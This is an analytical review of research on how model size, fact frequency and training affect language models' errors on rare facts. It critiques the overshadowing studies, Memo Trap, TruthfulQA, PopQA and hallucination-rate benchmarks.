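Both papers also offer a mathematical argument. It gives an upper limit on a model's error on the common statements, including ones it has not seen. In simplified notation, the Zhang and colleagues result is

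true error ≲ training error + 2μC + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

m is the number of common statements, and δ is the probability that the limit fails. C is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family of possible models can fit random noise. μ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the model's output, and in the paper's derivation it shrinks as L grows.

Increasing the number of common statements, m, makes the last term smaller. With δ = 0.05, it falls from 0.55 at m = 5 to 0.12 at m = 100. A longer shared prompt makes μ smaller. Zhang and colleagues conclude that in both cases the model generalizes better from the common statements, and that this over-generalization produces wrong answers to rare prompts.

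The last step is an interpretation, not part of the proof. The formula sets an upper limit on the error for common statements and contains no term for the answer to a rare prompt. Lowering this limit doesn't guarantee a lower error, because the actual error may already have been well below it. The formula also depends on the number of common statements, not on their ratio to rare ones. Doubling the number of both common and rare statements would lower the limit without changing the ratio.

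Zhang and colleagues do not derive the effect of model size, because they treat everything except m and L as constant. Size would affect the formula mainly through the training error and C. A larger network can usually fit more random noise, so C would tend to grow and raise the limit. By the paper's reasoning, that would mean less generalization and less overshadowing, unless a lower training error offset the increase in C. The formula therefore gives no clear prediction about size.

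### The evidence on model size

The Pythia models give the best comparison because their pretraining data were identical. In the 2024 synthetic results, their average R barely changed between 160 million parameters (77.3%) and 1.4 billion (78.4%), an almost ninefold increase in size. Only the 2.8-billion-parameter model had a noticeably higher average, at 82.1%.

The averages also combine opposite trends. Pythia-2.8B's rate was 16.8 points higher than Pythia-160M's at 10:1 and 10.9 points higher at 25:1, but 5.6 points lower at 50:1 and 3.1 points lower at 100:1. Pythia-1B had the lowest rate of the five models at 10:1 and the highest at 100:1. The reported variation across five runs was less than one point, so random differences between runs don't easily explain these jumps, which are larger than the supposed trend with size.

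The rest of the evidence comes mainly from comparing different model families. Llama-2 was pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on about 300 billion, so size alone can't explain a difference between them. Models of similar size also differed. Phi-2 and Pythia-2.8B have nearly the same number of parameters, but Phi-2's synthetic average was 6.6 points higher, more than the whole difference between the smallest and largest Pythia models. On the time questions at 100:1, Llama-2-7B was 11 points above Mistral-7B. Phi-2 also had a higher rate than GPT-J at three of the four ratios, although GPT-J is about twice its size.

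A comparison of two Llama-2 models avoids some of these problems. On a test set called Celebrity, the 2024 paper reports an average rate of 82.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 86.1% for the 13-billion version. The 3.4-point difference is in the direction Zhang and colleagues predict, but it comes from one pair of models on one test.

#### Different numbers of training updates

An even more serious problem is that the smaller and larger models were trained differently. In both papers, the appendix lists a batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each change to its parameters, of 16 for the Pythia models and Phi-2 and 1 for GPT-J, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. All of these models had the same learning rate and trained for 40 epochs, so on a task with 1,980 statements, the smaller models would get 4,950 updates and the larger ones 79,200. The appendix gives no batch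 size for the 13-billion-parameter Llama.

This difference could lower R, because more updates might help a model memorise the rare statements. It could also raise R, because a model that has barely begun to learn may first need more updates to pick up the common pattern. Single examples also produce noisier updates than batches of 16. To separate these effects from size, the researchers would have to train every model with the same batch size and compare them at several points during training.

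The 2025 paper describes its models trained on synthetic data as pretrained from scratch. If so, differences in earlier pretraining would not affect those runs, though differences in architecture and probably batch size still would. But the appendix gives settings only for finetuning and lists the time needed to finetune Llama-2-7B on the synthetic data, so it's unclear which models started from scratch.

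#### Small samples and inconsistent results

Each natural-language task in the 2025 paper has only ten rare statements per ratio. Zhang and colleagues used ratios of 2:1, 5:1, 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 and 100:1 and made ten sets for each, with one rare statement per set. One set at every ratio comes to 198 statements, and ten of each give the 1,980 listed in the appendix. If the true HR is 30%, the standard error with ten statements is about 14 percentage points, which is large compared with the differences between models in the size plots. Repeating the training five times doesn't remove this error if the same ten statements appear each time.

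The 2024 paper also contains conflicting figures for the synthetic data. In the main results, Phi-2 averages 88.7% and Pythia-1B 78.4%. In a later table about detecting overshadowing, they average 43.2% and 35.1%, while Llama-2-7B falls only from 90.3% to 81.0%. The gap between Llama-2-7B and Phi-2 is therefore 1.6 points in one table and 37.8 in the other. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The prompts may have had different lengths, in which case the apparent effect of model size depends heavily on prompt length.

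### Overshadowing during training

In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled follow-up. They trained Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on synthetic statements, using the same learning rate and a batch size of 16 for every model. They measured R after each epoch instead of only at the end, using 500 common and 500 rare prompts. As in the earlier size experiment, L was 5.

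R often rose to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to 0%. Both changes happened sooner in larger models, so whether larger models overshadow more depends on when training stops. Early on, a large model may have a higher rate than a small one because only the large model has learned the common pattern. Later, the large model may have a lower rate because it has learned the exceptions first. A comparison after a fixed 40 epochs, like the one in the earlier papers, can measure models at different stages of learning.

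Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall by tracking how much of the training loss comes from rare statements. At first, common statements account for most of the loss, so training mainly improves the answers to those. As the model learns them, rare statements make up a growing share of the remaining loss, and training begins to correct the model's errors on them. The researchers also examined attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens influence a prediction. During recovery, some heads began to focus strongly on the token that distinguishes the rare statement from the common ones.

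More training data slowed recovery. With an imbalance ratio of 5, a dataset of 2.6 million tokens contains about 72,000 different rare statements, and one of 26 million tokens contains ten times as many, so the model has more exceptions to learn. The number of rare statements also explains the odd result that recovery was faster at a ratio of 100 than at 5. Both datasets had the same number of tokens, so the more imbalanced one had only about 4,300 rare statements.

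The fall to 0% is strong evidence that overshadowing need not remain after training, at least for models of this size and simple synthetic facts, but it doesn't show that the same happens in ordinary language models. Huang and colleagues expect overshadowing to persist there because real training text is so large and varied that models never learn many rare statements well enough. In another experiment, with invented facts in natural language, the smallest model recovered more slowly than on random tokens. Real pretraining also doesn't usually repeat all of its text for dozens of epochs.

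### The effect of the imbalance ratio

The effect of imbalance is much more consistent than the effect of size. In the 2024 results for time, location and synthetic statements, R rose at every step from 10:1 to 100:1 in all 19 series of measurements. The total increase ranged from 9.8 points for Pythia-410M on the time questions to 60.6 points for Pythia-1B on synthetic data. Each series follows a single model with the same batch size at every ratio, so differences in model family or batch size can't explain this pattern.

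Each set described in the 2025 appendix contains only one rare statement, whatever the ratio, so the model sees that statement 40 times whether it has 2 competitors or 100. If only the absolute number of mentions mattered, adding common statements should make no difference. The results therefore count against the simplest version of the coverage gap, in which a fact's own frequency alone determines whether a model learns it. They are compatible with a version in which competition delays learning but stops mattering once the model has stored the rare fact, as happened in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

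A useful further test would increase the numbers of common and rare statements together, keeping their ratio fixed. A model could train on 5 Dubai statements and 1 Istanbul statement, then on 50 and 10, with the 10 Istanbul statements all describing the Majorette event in different words. If the ratio determined the error rate, R should stay about the same. If the model mainly needed more chances to learn the rare fact, R should fall. Zhang and colleagues varied only the number of common statements in each set, so their results can't show which would happen.

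## Tests on which larger models did worse: Memo Trap and TruthfulQA

Zhang and colleagues compared their result on model size to Memo Trap, a test on which larger models had already done worse than smaller ones. Larger models had also tended to do worse on TruthfulQA two years before. In both tests, a common continuation is the wrong answer. The original results date from 2021 to 2023 and are now mostly outdated, because later models reversed the TruthfulQA trend and one large model partly reversed the Memo Trap trend.

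### Memo Trap

Memo Trap comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest awarded prizes to 11 of its 99 submissions (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). In a typical Memo Trap item, the prompt is an instruction to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The model is right if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder", the usual ending. Each of the 936 items has two options, so guessing scores about 50%.

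The organisers tested families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and others, with up to 280 billion parameters. In most families, accuracy fell at every step up in size. The exceptions were OPT and Google's PaLM, which improved slightly at the largest sizes but still fell overall from above 50% to below it. GPT-4 also scored below 50% and lower than every GPT-3 model. All the GPT-3 models were trained on the same amount of text, as were all the Anthropic ones, so extra text can't explain the decline within those two families.

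McKenzie and colleagues attribute the decline to a conflict between what the model learned in training and the information in the prompt. Larger models seem to rely more on what they learned in training. During the training of Anthropic's larger models, accuracy on Memo Trap first rose and then fell. Huang and colleagues saw the reverse with overshadowing, where more training eventually removed the errors.

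Part of the decline may occur only because larger models have memorised more proverbs. A model that has never learned "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" will not favour "fonder" and will score about 50% by chance. Zhang and colleagues' measure R corrects for this kind of difference, but Memo Trap does not. A fairer comparison would use only proverbs that every model in the family completes correctly without an instruction in the prompt.

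### The partial reversal in PaLM

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues ran the 11 prize-winning tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the original contest. On six tasks, accuracy fell and then rose as the models got larger, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Accuracy rose steadily on one task and kept falling on the other four. The table shows PaLM's percentage accuracy on Memo Trap with four kinds of prompt.

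| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| One randomly chosen example | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| One fixed example | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| The fixed example with written reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |

Without an example, the 540-billion-parameter model did 9.2 points better than the 62-billion one, though still worse than random guessing. With 936 items, the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so the improvement is probably real. Both models were trained on 780 billion tokens, which makes this a fair test of size. The initial drop is harder to interpret because the smallest model was trained on only 40 billion tokens, so going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters also meant training on about 20 times as much text.

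Wei and colleagues suggest that the U shape arises because each task contains an easier "distractor task". For Memo Trap, this is reciting the famous quote. A small model can do neither task and guesses, a medium-sized model recites, and a large enough model follows the instruction. They did not test this idea experimentally, and it doesn't predict the model size at which the reversal should come. On Redefine, where a prompt might redefine π as 462 and then ask for its first digit, PaLM's accuracy kept falling, from 71.5% to 44.1%.

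Papers sometimes cite inverse scaling results that no longer hold for larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey published in October, still illustrates inverse scaling with Hindsight Neglect, a prize-winning task about whether a bet was sensible given its odds. But PaLM's accuracy on that task rose from 20.0% at 8 billion parameters to 88.3% at 540 billion, and GPT-4 scored 100%.

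#### Prompts, instruction tuning and reasoning

The prompt affected Memo Trap scores more than model size did. Without an example, accuracy rose by only 6.7 points from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters. At 540 billion parameters, the fixed example raised accuracy from 40.2% to 65.9%, and adding written reasoning to the example raised it to 82.5%. The larger PaLM models could evidently produce the unusual ending, but often didn't when given only the instruction.

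The 16.6-point gain is an uncertain measure of how much reasoning helped, because the scoring also changed. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two endings when the model didn't reason, but when it did, they required it to write an answer that exactly matched the right one. The smallest model's 4.5% probably reflects trouble with this format, since it scored 55.1% with the same example and no reasoning. Reasoning also doesn't always help. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude models got worse at predicting grades as they reasoned for longer, although a few worked examples in the prompt removed the effect.

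Instruction tuning, further training to follow users' requests, did not solve Memo Trap in the models that McKenzie and colleagues tested. An early version of GPT-4 trained on human feedback also scored below 50%. On Resisting Correction, a related task that requires the model to repeat a sentence without fixing its typos, performance declined more steeply with size in tuned versions of GPT-3 and Anthropic's models. These were early forms of tuning, so the results are weak evidence about the much more heavily trained assistants of 2026.

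### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, a superstition or a fictional story. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the 350-million-parameter version answered, "You smash a mirror," while the 175-billion-parameter version predicted seven years of bad luck.

An answer counts as truthful if it avoids stating a falsehood, so "I have no comment" is truthful. Human judges also rated whether each answer was informative. When a person with internet access answered a sample of the questions, 94% of the answers were truthful and 87% were both truthful and informative. The table gives the results for GPT-3, in percent. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the fraction of informative answers that were truthful.

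| GPT-3 size | Truthful | Informative | Both | True among informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 | 19.5 |
| 1.3B | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 | 22.4 |
| 6.7B | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
| 175B | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 18.6 |

Truthfulness fell by 16.6 points, but the fraction of answers that were both true and informative rose by 4 points. Most of the smallest model's truthful answers were empty or beside the point, like the one about the mirror. Such truthful answers made up 22.8% of all its answers, compared with 2.2% of the largest model's. At every size, about a fifth of informative answers were true. GPT-Neo and GPT-J showed a similar pattern. Truthfulness fell from 43.6% at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion, while the fraction of answers that were both true and informative rose from 10.3% to 18.2%.

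The larger models stated more falsehoods, but they had not lost correct answers that the small models gave. A multiple-choice version gives better evidence that size itself shifted models toward false answers. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to prepared true and false answers, so the model can't avoid the question. On this version, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was 12% less truthful than the smallest GPT-Neo.

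#### Imitation as the explanation

Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely given the training text. A larger model fits that text better, so it should produce more imitative falsehoods. To check that the odd style of the questions didn't cause the larger models' worse scores, they changed one to three words in each question to make an ordinary one. For example, they replaced "fortune cookies" with "chocolate chip cookies" in a question about where the cookies originated. Larger models did better on these control questions. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the results.

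Lin and colleagues chose the questions in a way that exaggerated GPT-3's decline. They wrote 437 of them by testing drafts on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and discarding those it consistently got right. On these filtered questions, truth scores, which range from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.29 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.14 for the largest. On the 380 others, they fell from 0.38 to 0.28, and the largest model did slightly better than the 6.7-billion-parameter one, which scored 0.26. GPT-J's decline suggests that filtering wasn't the only cause, though GPT-J was trained on text similar to GPT-3's and might share many of its errors.

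Lin and colleagues did not search the training text for the misconceptions, so their evidence for imitation is indirect. Some articles call the belief that broken mirrors bring bad luck a superstition, and the study does not show whether these outnumber passages that repeat the belief as fact.

### TruthfulQA after 2021

Instructions alone raised the largest GPT-3's truthfulness from 20.4% to 58.1%. The prompt told it to avoid common myths and to decline to answer unless certain. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so most of the improvement came from declining to answer.

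Lin and colleagues later added results showing scores rising with size among the largest models of three newer families. One was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences. Another was an Anthropic model trained to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful and honest answers. Anthropic's models without that extra training did worse as they got larger, as older models had. This comparison is the best evidence that post-training (any training after the initial likelihood training) can reverse the decline. The third family, DeepMind's Gopher, had no such training but learned from more carefully filtered text, so the choice of text may also matter.

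The gains with size were still small. By straight-line extrapolation, an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48% on the multiple-choice task. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice, and they were right. In January 2025 the TruthfulQA team released a version with one true and one false answer per question, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, and judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on it.

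The team also reported that scores now tend to improve with scale even in base models, which have had no post-training. Base models still score well below chat models of the same general ability, so post-training seems to improve scores in a way that size does not. It is less clear why base models improved, because newer ones are often larger but are also trained on more text and different text. That text may include TruthfulQA itself, which has been public since 2021. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that test questions in training data inflate scores across many benchmarks. The team was unsure whether the base-model trend holds when models write their own answers, as in the original test.

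Another problem with recent multiple-choice scores is that the wording of the options gives away some of the answers. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the older multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-answer version is harder to game, but its wording still gives away some answers. In *Judging by the Cover* (September 2026), a simple classifier picked out true answers 68.9% of the time from features like length, hedging and an opening "No", which beat 16 of the 18 models on a public TruthfulQA leaderboard that month. Removing the most revealing pairs changed the ranking of 14 open models only slightly (a rank correlation of 0.915). The test can therefore still show which of two models is better, but a score of 70%, for example, is hard to interpret.

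None of these TruthfulQA results separates the effect of step-by-step reasoning from the effects of size and post-training. Doing so would require running the same model with and without reasoning on questions it had not seen in training.

### False text and rare true text

Training text often states the falsehoods that TruthfulQA tests for. Suppose 70% of the passages about smashing a mirror go on to predict bad luck. A model that matched the text perfectly would give that continuation a probability of 70%. Lin and colleagues always took the model's most probable output, so this model would predict bad luck every time. A smaller model with a poorer fit might say something vague instead and get a better score. A better fit to the text can therefore lead to more errors, and more text of the same kind wouldn't help.

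In the overshadowing experiments, the training statement about Majorette always ends in "Istanbul", so a model that matched the training text perfectly would give that answer. The experiment counts "Dubai" as an error, and "Dubai" also contradicts the training text. If larger models fit the text better, they should eventually make fewer such errors, as the models trained by Huang and colleagues did. The TruthfulQA trend is therefore weak support for the claim that overshadowing grows with size.

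Memo Trap doesn't support that claim much better. The training text quotes the proverb correctly, and "fonder" is wrong only because the prompt requires a different ending. A model can therefore fail the item without having learned anything false about the proverb. A question about a rare fact also requires the model to retrieve something that appeared only a few times in its training text, whereas the Memo Trap prompt contains the right answer.

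Researchers could test the imitation account directly on models with public training text, such as OLMo. They could count how many passages assert each TruthfulQA misconception and how many deny it, then compare base models of several sizes trained on the same text. If imitation caused the old trend, larger models should do worse mainly on questions where the assertions outnumber the denials.

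## Accuracy on rare facts from 2022 to 2026

Memo Trap and TruthfulQA test whether models repeat familiar text, not how many obscure facts they know. Two studies from 2022 tested models on obscure facts, and both concluded that larger models would stay poor at recalling them for a long time. The best models of 2026 answer many more difficult factual questions correctly than those of 2022, but they also differ in training text, training length and post-training, so the improvement can't all be attributed to size. How often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined has no consistent relationship with size.

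All the results below are closed-book, meaning that the model answers from memory without searching for documents or receiving any.

### The BLOOM forecast

Kandpal and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and counted the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. To check the counts, they read one counted document for each of 300 questions. Only 33% of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A question with ten counted documents may therefore have only about three that answer it.

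The largest models tested came from BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant documents in the training data, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model.

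Confusing questions are unlikely to explain models' lower accuracy on rare facts, because people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether relevant documents cause a model to learn a fact. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold range of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents (about 30% of C4) and trained a new model on the rest. The new model was much less accurate on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions with few, so the deletion made little difference there. This is good evidence that documents about common facts help a model learn them, but it reveals little about rare facts, because the first model had learned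 hardly any. The experiment could also have tested for frequency-driven errors, because the deletion removed documents that paired the subject with the right answer and left most of those that paired it with a competitor. However, the paper reports only accuracy, not which wrong answers the new model gave.

The forecast itself comes from BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues fitted a line of the form

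accuracy = a + b log₁₀(N)

where N is the number of parameters, so every tenfold increase in size adds b percentage points. The line fitted well (R² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect). Extending it to human accuracy gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters, or one quintillion. The introduction to the same paper mentions one quadrillion, a thousand times fewer. The required size varied between model families and question sets, which may explain the discrepancy.

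Both figures are far outside the range of the data. The BLOOM models span 2.5 orders of magnitude in size, and a quintillion parameters is another 6.75 beyond the largest. On this line, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi-K3.1-Pro, would close about 18% of the gap between the largest BLOOM model and people, or 32% if the quadrillion figure is right.

The forecast was also more pessimistic because its target was set by people who could read the relevant text, while BLOOM had to answer from memory. Because the scale is logarithmic, lowering the target by b points would cut the required size tenfold.

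### PopQA

*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The questions cover 16 relations, such as occupation, director and country. The researchers tested ten models, the smallest with 1.3 billion parameters and the largest GPT-3. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model answered 25% of the questions correctly, and GPT-3 answered 35%.

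On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, accuracy was 15% for the 6-billion-parameter model, 16% for the 20-billion-parameter model and 19% for the newest GPT-3. Larger models improved mostly on subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more than 10,000 views a month. The researchers concluded that scaling "fails to appreciably improve memorization of factual knowledge in the long tail".

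The low scores probably include many lucky guesses. A model can often guess a person's nationality from their name, and "red" is a reasonable guess for an unknown colour. Suppose a model could guess 12% of the 4,000 answers correctly without any information about the subjects. Accuracies of 15% and 19% would then mean that the 6-billion-parameter model had learned roughly 3% of the remaining answers and GPT-3 roughly 8%. Both shares are small, but GPT-3's is more than double the other model's. The comparison with GPT-3 is also loose, because the other models' prompts included 15 worked examples and GPT-3's included none.

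Accuracy correlated more strongly with popularity in larger models, with a correlation of about 0.1 for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for GPT-3. This increase could reflect a bias that grows with size, but the coverage-gap explanation also predicts that the correlation will rise while models learn the popular facts, then fall once they learn the obscure ones.

The two studies differ on how much model size helps with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found steady gains and described scaling as highly beneficial, although the gains were too slow to reach human accuracy at any practical size. The PopQA study found almost no gain. One possible reason is that a question in the BLOOM forecast could have had dozens of relevant documents, while some of PopQA's least popular subjects may hardly have appeared in the training text.

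### Questions with two documented answers

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested 32 recent models on facts about which sources disagree. They used a language model to find pairs of contradictory web pages among those that a standard quality filter would discard. An AI agent with web access, and then human reviewers, checked that independent sources supported both answers. This produced 1,094 questions about 402 disagreements. One question is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which sources give as either 26 or 27 August 1910.

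The prompt asked models to state every value they remembered if sources disagreed, and to admit it if they didn't know. Another model sorted the responses into three categories:

- Complete recall: the response contains all the verified answers and nothing wrong.
- Partial recall: it contains at least one verified answer but not all of them, and nothing wrong.
- Failed recall: it contains no verified answer, or it contains a wrong one.

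Failed recall therefore includes admissions of ignorance, errors, and responses that add a wrong date to a right one. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, in percent. The last column is the percentage of non-failing responses that had complete recall.

| Qwen3.5 size | Complete | Partial | Failed | Complete among not failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 1.65 | 17.00 | 81.35 | 8.8 |
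| 4B | 9.69 | 39.03 | 51.28 | 19.9 |
| 9B | 12.25 | 46.25 | 41.50 | 20.9 |
| 27B | 19.47 | 55.48 | 25.05 | 26.0 |
| 35B | 21.02 | 55.94 | 23.03 | 27.3 |
| 122B | 28.24 | 57.22 | 14.53 | 33.1 |
| 397B | 32.27 | 59.23 | 8.50 | 35.3 |

The largest model failed on about a tenth as many questions as the smallest. Complete recall rose much less in absolute terms, reaching only 52.38% even in the best model in the study, Kimi-K3, a shortfall that Pan and colleagues emphasise. Most of the rise in partial recall, from 17.00% to 59.23%, came from questions that the smallest model had failed. Larger models were also more likely to give both answers when they gave any (last column), so the rise doesn't mean that they became more one-sided.

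These questions are easier than the paper's description of them as long-tail facts suggests, because many concern well-known subjects even though the web pages are obscure. Besides Mother Teresa, they cover Marilyn Monroe's death, Frederick Douglass's birth and the death toll of the 1918 flu. The checking process also favoured well-documented facts, since an independent source such as Wikipedia had to support both answers. The low failure rate of the largest models is therefore weak evidence about facts that appear only a few times in the training text.

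Partial recall does not always mean that the model has forgotten the other answer. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave both 5 and 4 August 1962 for Monroe's death without step-by-step reasoning, but with reasoning it gave only 5 August and added that no reputable source disagreed. A model may also leave out a date because it classifies the date as a mistake. Many of the complete responses gave 27 August as the day of Mother Teresa's baptism.

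Pan and colleagues also counted how many pages in their web collection supported each answer. An increase of one standard deviation in pages for the rarer answer was associated with complete recall 15.1 points higher, while the same increase for the common answer was associated with recall 4.0 points lower. The number of pages for the rarer answer therefore seems to matter more than the number for the common one. If only the ratio between the two counts mattered, the effects should be about equal and opposite, provided that both counts vary to a similar degree. The results are correlations averaged over all the models, and the counts don't come from the models' own training text. The paper also doesn't break the results down by model size, which would show whether competition between answers matters less in larger models.

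### Other factual tests

The simplest check on the 2022 studies would be to run current models on PopQA's least popular questions. Head-to-Tail, a 2024 benchmark by Sun, Xu and colleagues, also groups its questions by popularity, and *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) tests longer answers with popularity controlled. But the scores that developers and testing firms now publicise mostly come from benchmarks whose questions were chosen for difficulty. A question can be difficult for reasons other than rarity, so higher scores on these tests are only indirect evidence about accuracy on rare facts. Badhe and colleagues describe the remaining failures on rare knowledge as poorly characterised.

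*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions on which GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reduced the set to 1,000 questions after finding incorrect reference answers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 70.2% on this version, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model. Because the two sets of questions differ, the gap between these scores isn't an exact measure of progress. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also kept only questions that were difficult for models, and all its answers appear in Wikipedia.

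*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) offers a better comparison over time. Its 6,000 questions, which GPT-5 wrote from authoritative sources, cover 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, both at 39%. Artificial Analysis (2025), citing Elon Musk, reported that Grok 4 already had 3 trillion parameters. On Artificial Analysis' later *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard for the original benchmark, Claude Fable 5 led with 65%.

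Part of that 26-point rise may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They tested drafts on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. As with the filtered questions in TruthfulQA, this lowers the scores of the models used for filtering more than those of later models. Leaked questions are a less likely explanation. Only 10% of the original questions are public, and on a revised version released in October 2026, the scores of 86 models on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

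### Wrong answers and abstention

Accuracy treats "I don't know" and a wrong answer alike. The AA-Omniscience prompt tells models that it is better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer, and the benchmark reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

Unlike HR in the overshadowing experiments, this rate counts every kind of wrong answer and leaves the questions that the model got right out of the denominator. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is therefore

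wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

A larger model with the same hallucination rate as a smaller one gives fewer wrong answers if its accuracy is higher. At a constant hallucination rate of 80%, raising accuracy from 20% to 60% cuts wrong answers from 64% to 32% of all questions.

The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This score and the equation above give the missing figures for several models, and the table marks those figures with "about". The two versions of the test used different questions because Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removed those that had become too easy.

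| Model | Version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 26% | about 22% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | about 49% | about 31% |
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 64% | about 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 81% | about 49% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | v1.1 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | v1.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |

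Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 and less than half as many wrong ones.

Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with public weights, accuracy clearly rose with size but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Later results vary even more widely. MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the original leaderboard, 1%. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post, quotes rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion. Because these three models come from different companies, the increase in their rates with size may not be an effect of size. A model of any size can also get a very low rate by declining nearly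 every question it can't answer.

The rate can change sharply from one release to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only 4 points. The rate can also move in the other direction. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A model that needed less confidence before answering would show this pattern. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, argue that models become overconfident during post-training because benchmarks reward guessing.

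Abstention can also distort comparisons of accuracy. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) compares multiple-choice questions about what a drug treats with questions about when patients should not take it (contraindications). Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, accuracy on treatment questions rose from 36.0% to 56.0%, while accuracy on contraindication questions fell from 28.1% to 25.1%, widening the gap from 7.9 to 30.9 points. But the smaller model rarely chose the option "Not enough information", so the larger one may have lost points because it declined more often, not because it knew less. The 3-point fall could also be due to chance, since there were only about 400 contraindication questions.

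None of these tests records whether a wrong answer was more common in the training text than the right one. They do set an upper limit on frequency-driven errors, since these can't outnumber all wrong answers. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the limit is about 5% of the questions. When a model can abstain, the identity from the start of the report becomes

rate of the common answer = share of questions answered wrongly × competitor share

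A low rate can therefore mean that the model's best guess is the right answer, or that its best guess is still the common answer but it abstains because its confidence is too low. Asking the model for its best guess whenever it abstains would help separate the two cases.

### Why the forecasts look too pessimistic

Kandpal and colleagues' forecast was for a BLOOM model with the same kind of training text as the others and many more parameters. No one has built a model close to that size, so better scores in 2026 don't refute the forecast. They do suggest that the forecast was a poor guide to what developers could achieve by changing more than the number of parameters.

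The amount of training text is the most obvious change. In 2022 the largest models learned from hundreds of billions of tokens, and several open models since then have used around 15 trillion. Kandpal and colleagues thought that increasing the text about fivefold wouldn't help much, but their results imply that larger increases would help more. The largest BLOOM model's accuracy was at least 30 points higher on questions with 10,000 relevant documents than on questions with 10, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase. If thirty times as much text brought thirty times as many documents about a fact, accuracy would rise by roughly 15 points without any increase in model size. This is a rough estimate, because it compares different questions instead of following the same ones as the text grows. If it is approximately right, the absolute number of documents about a fact matters, not only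 the imbalance ratio, which would stay the same.

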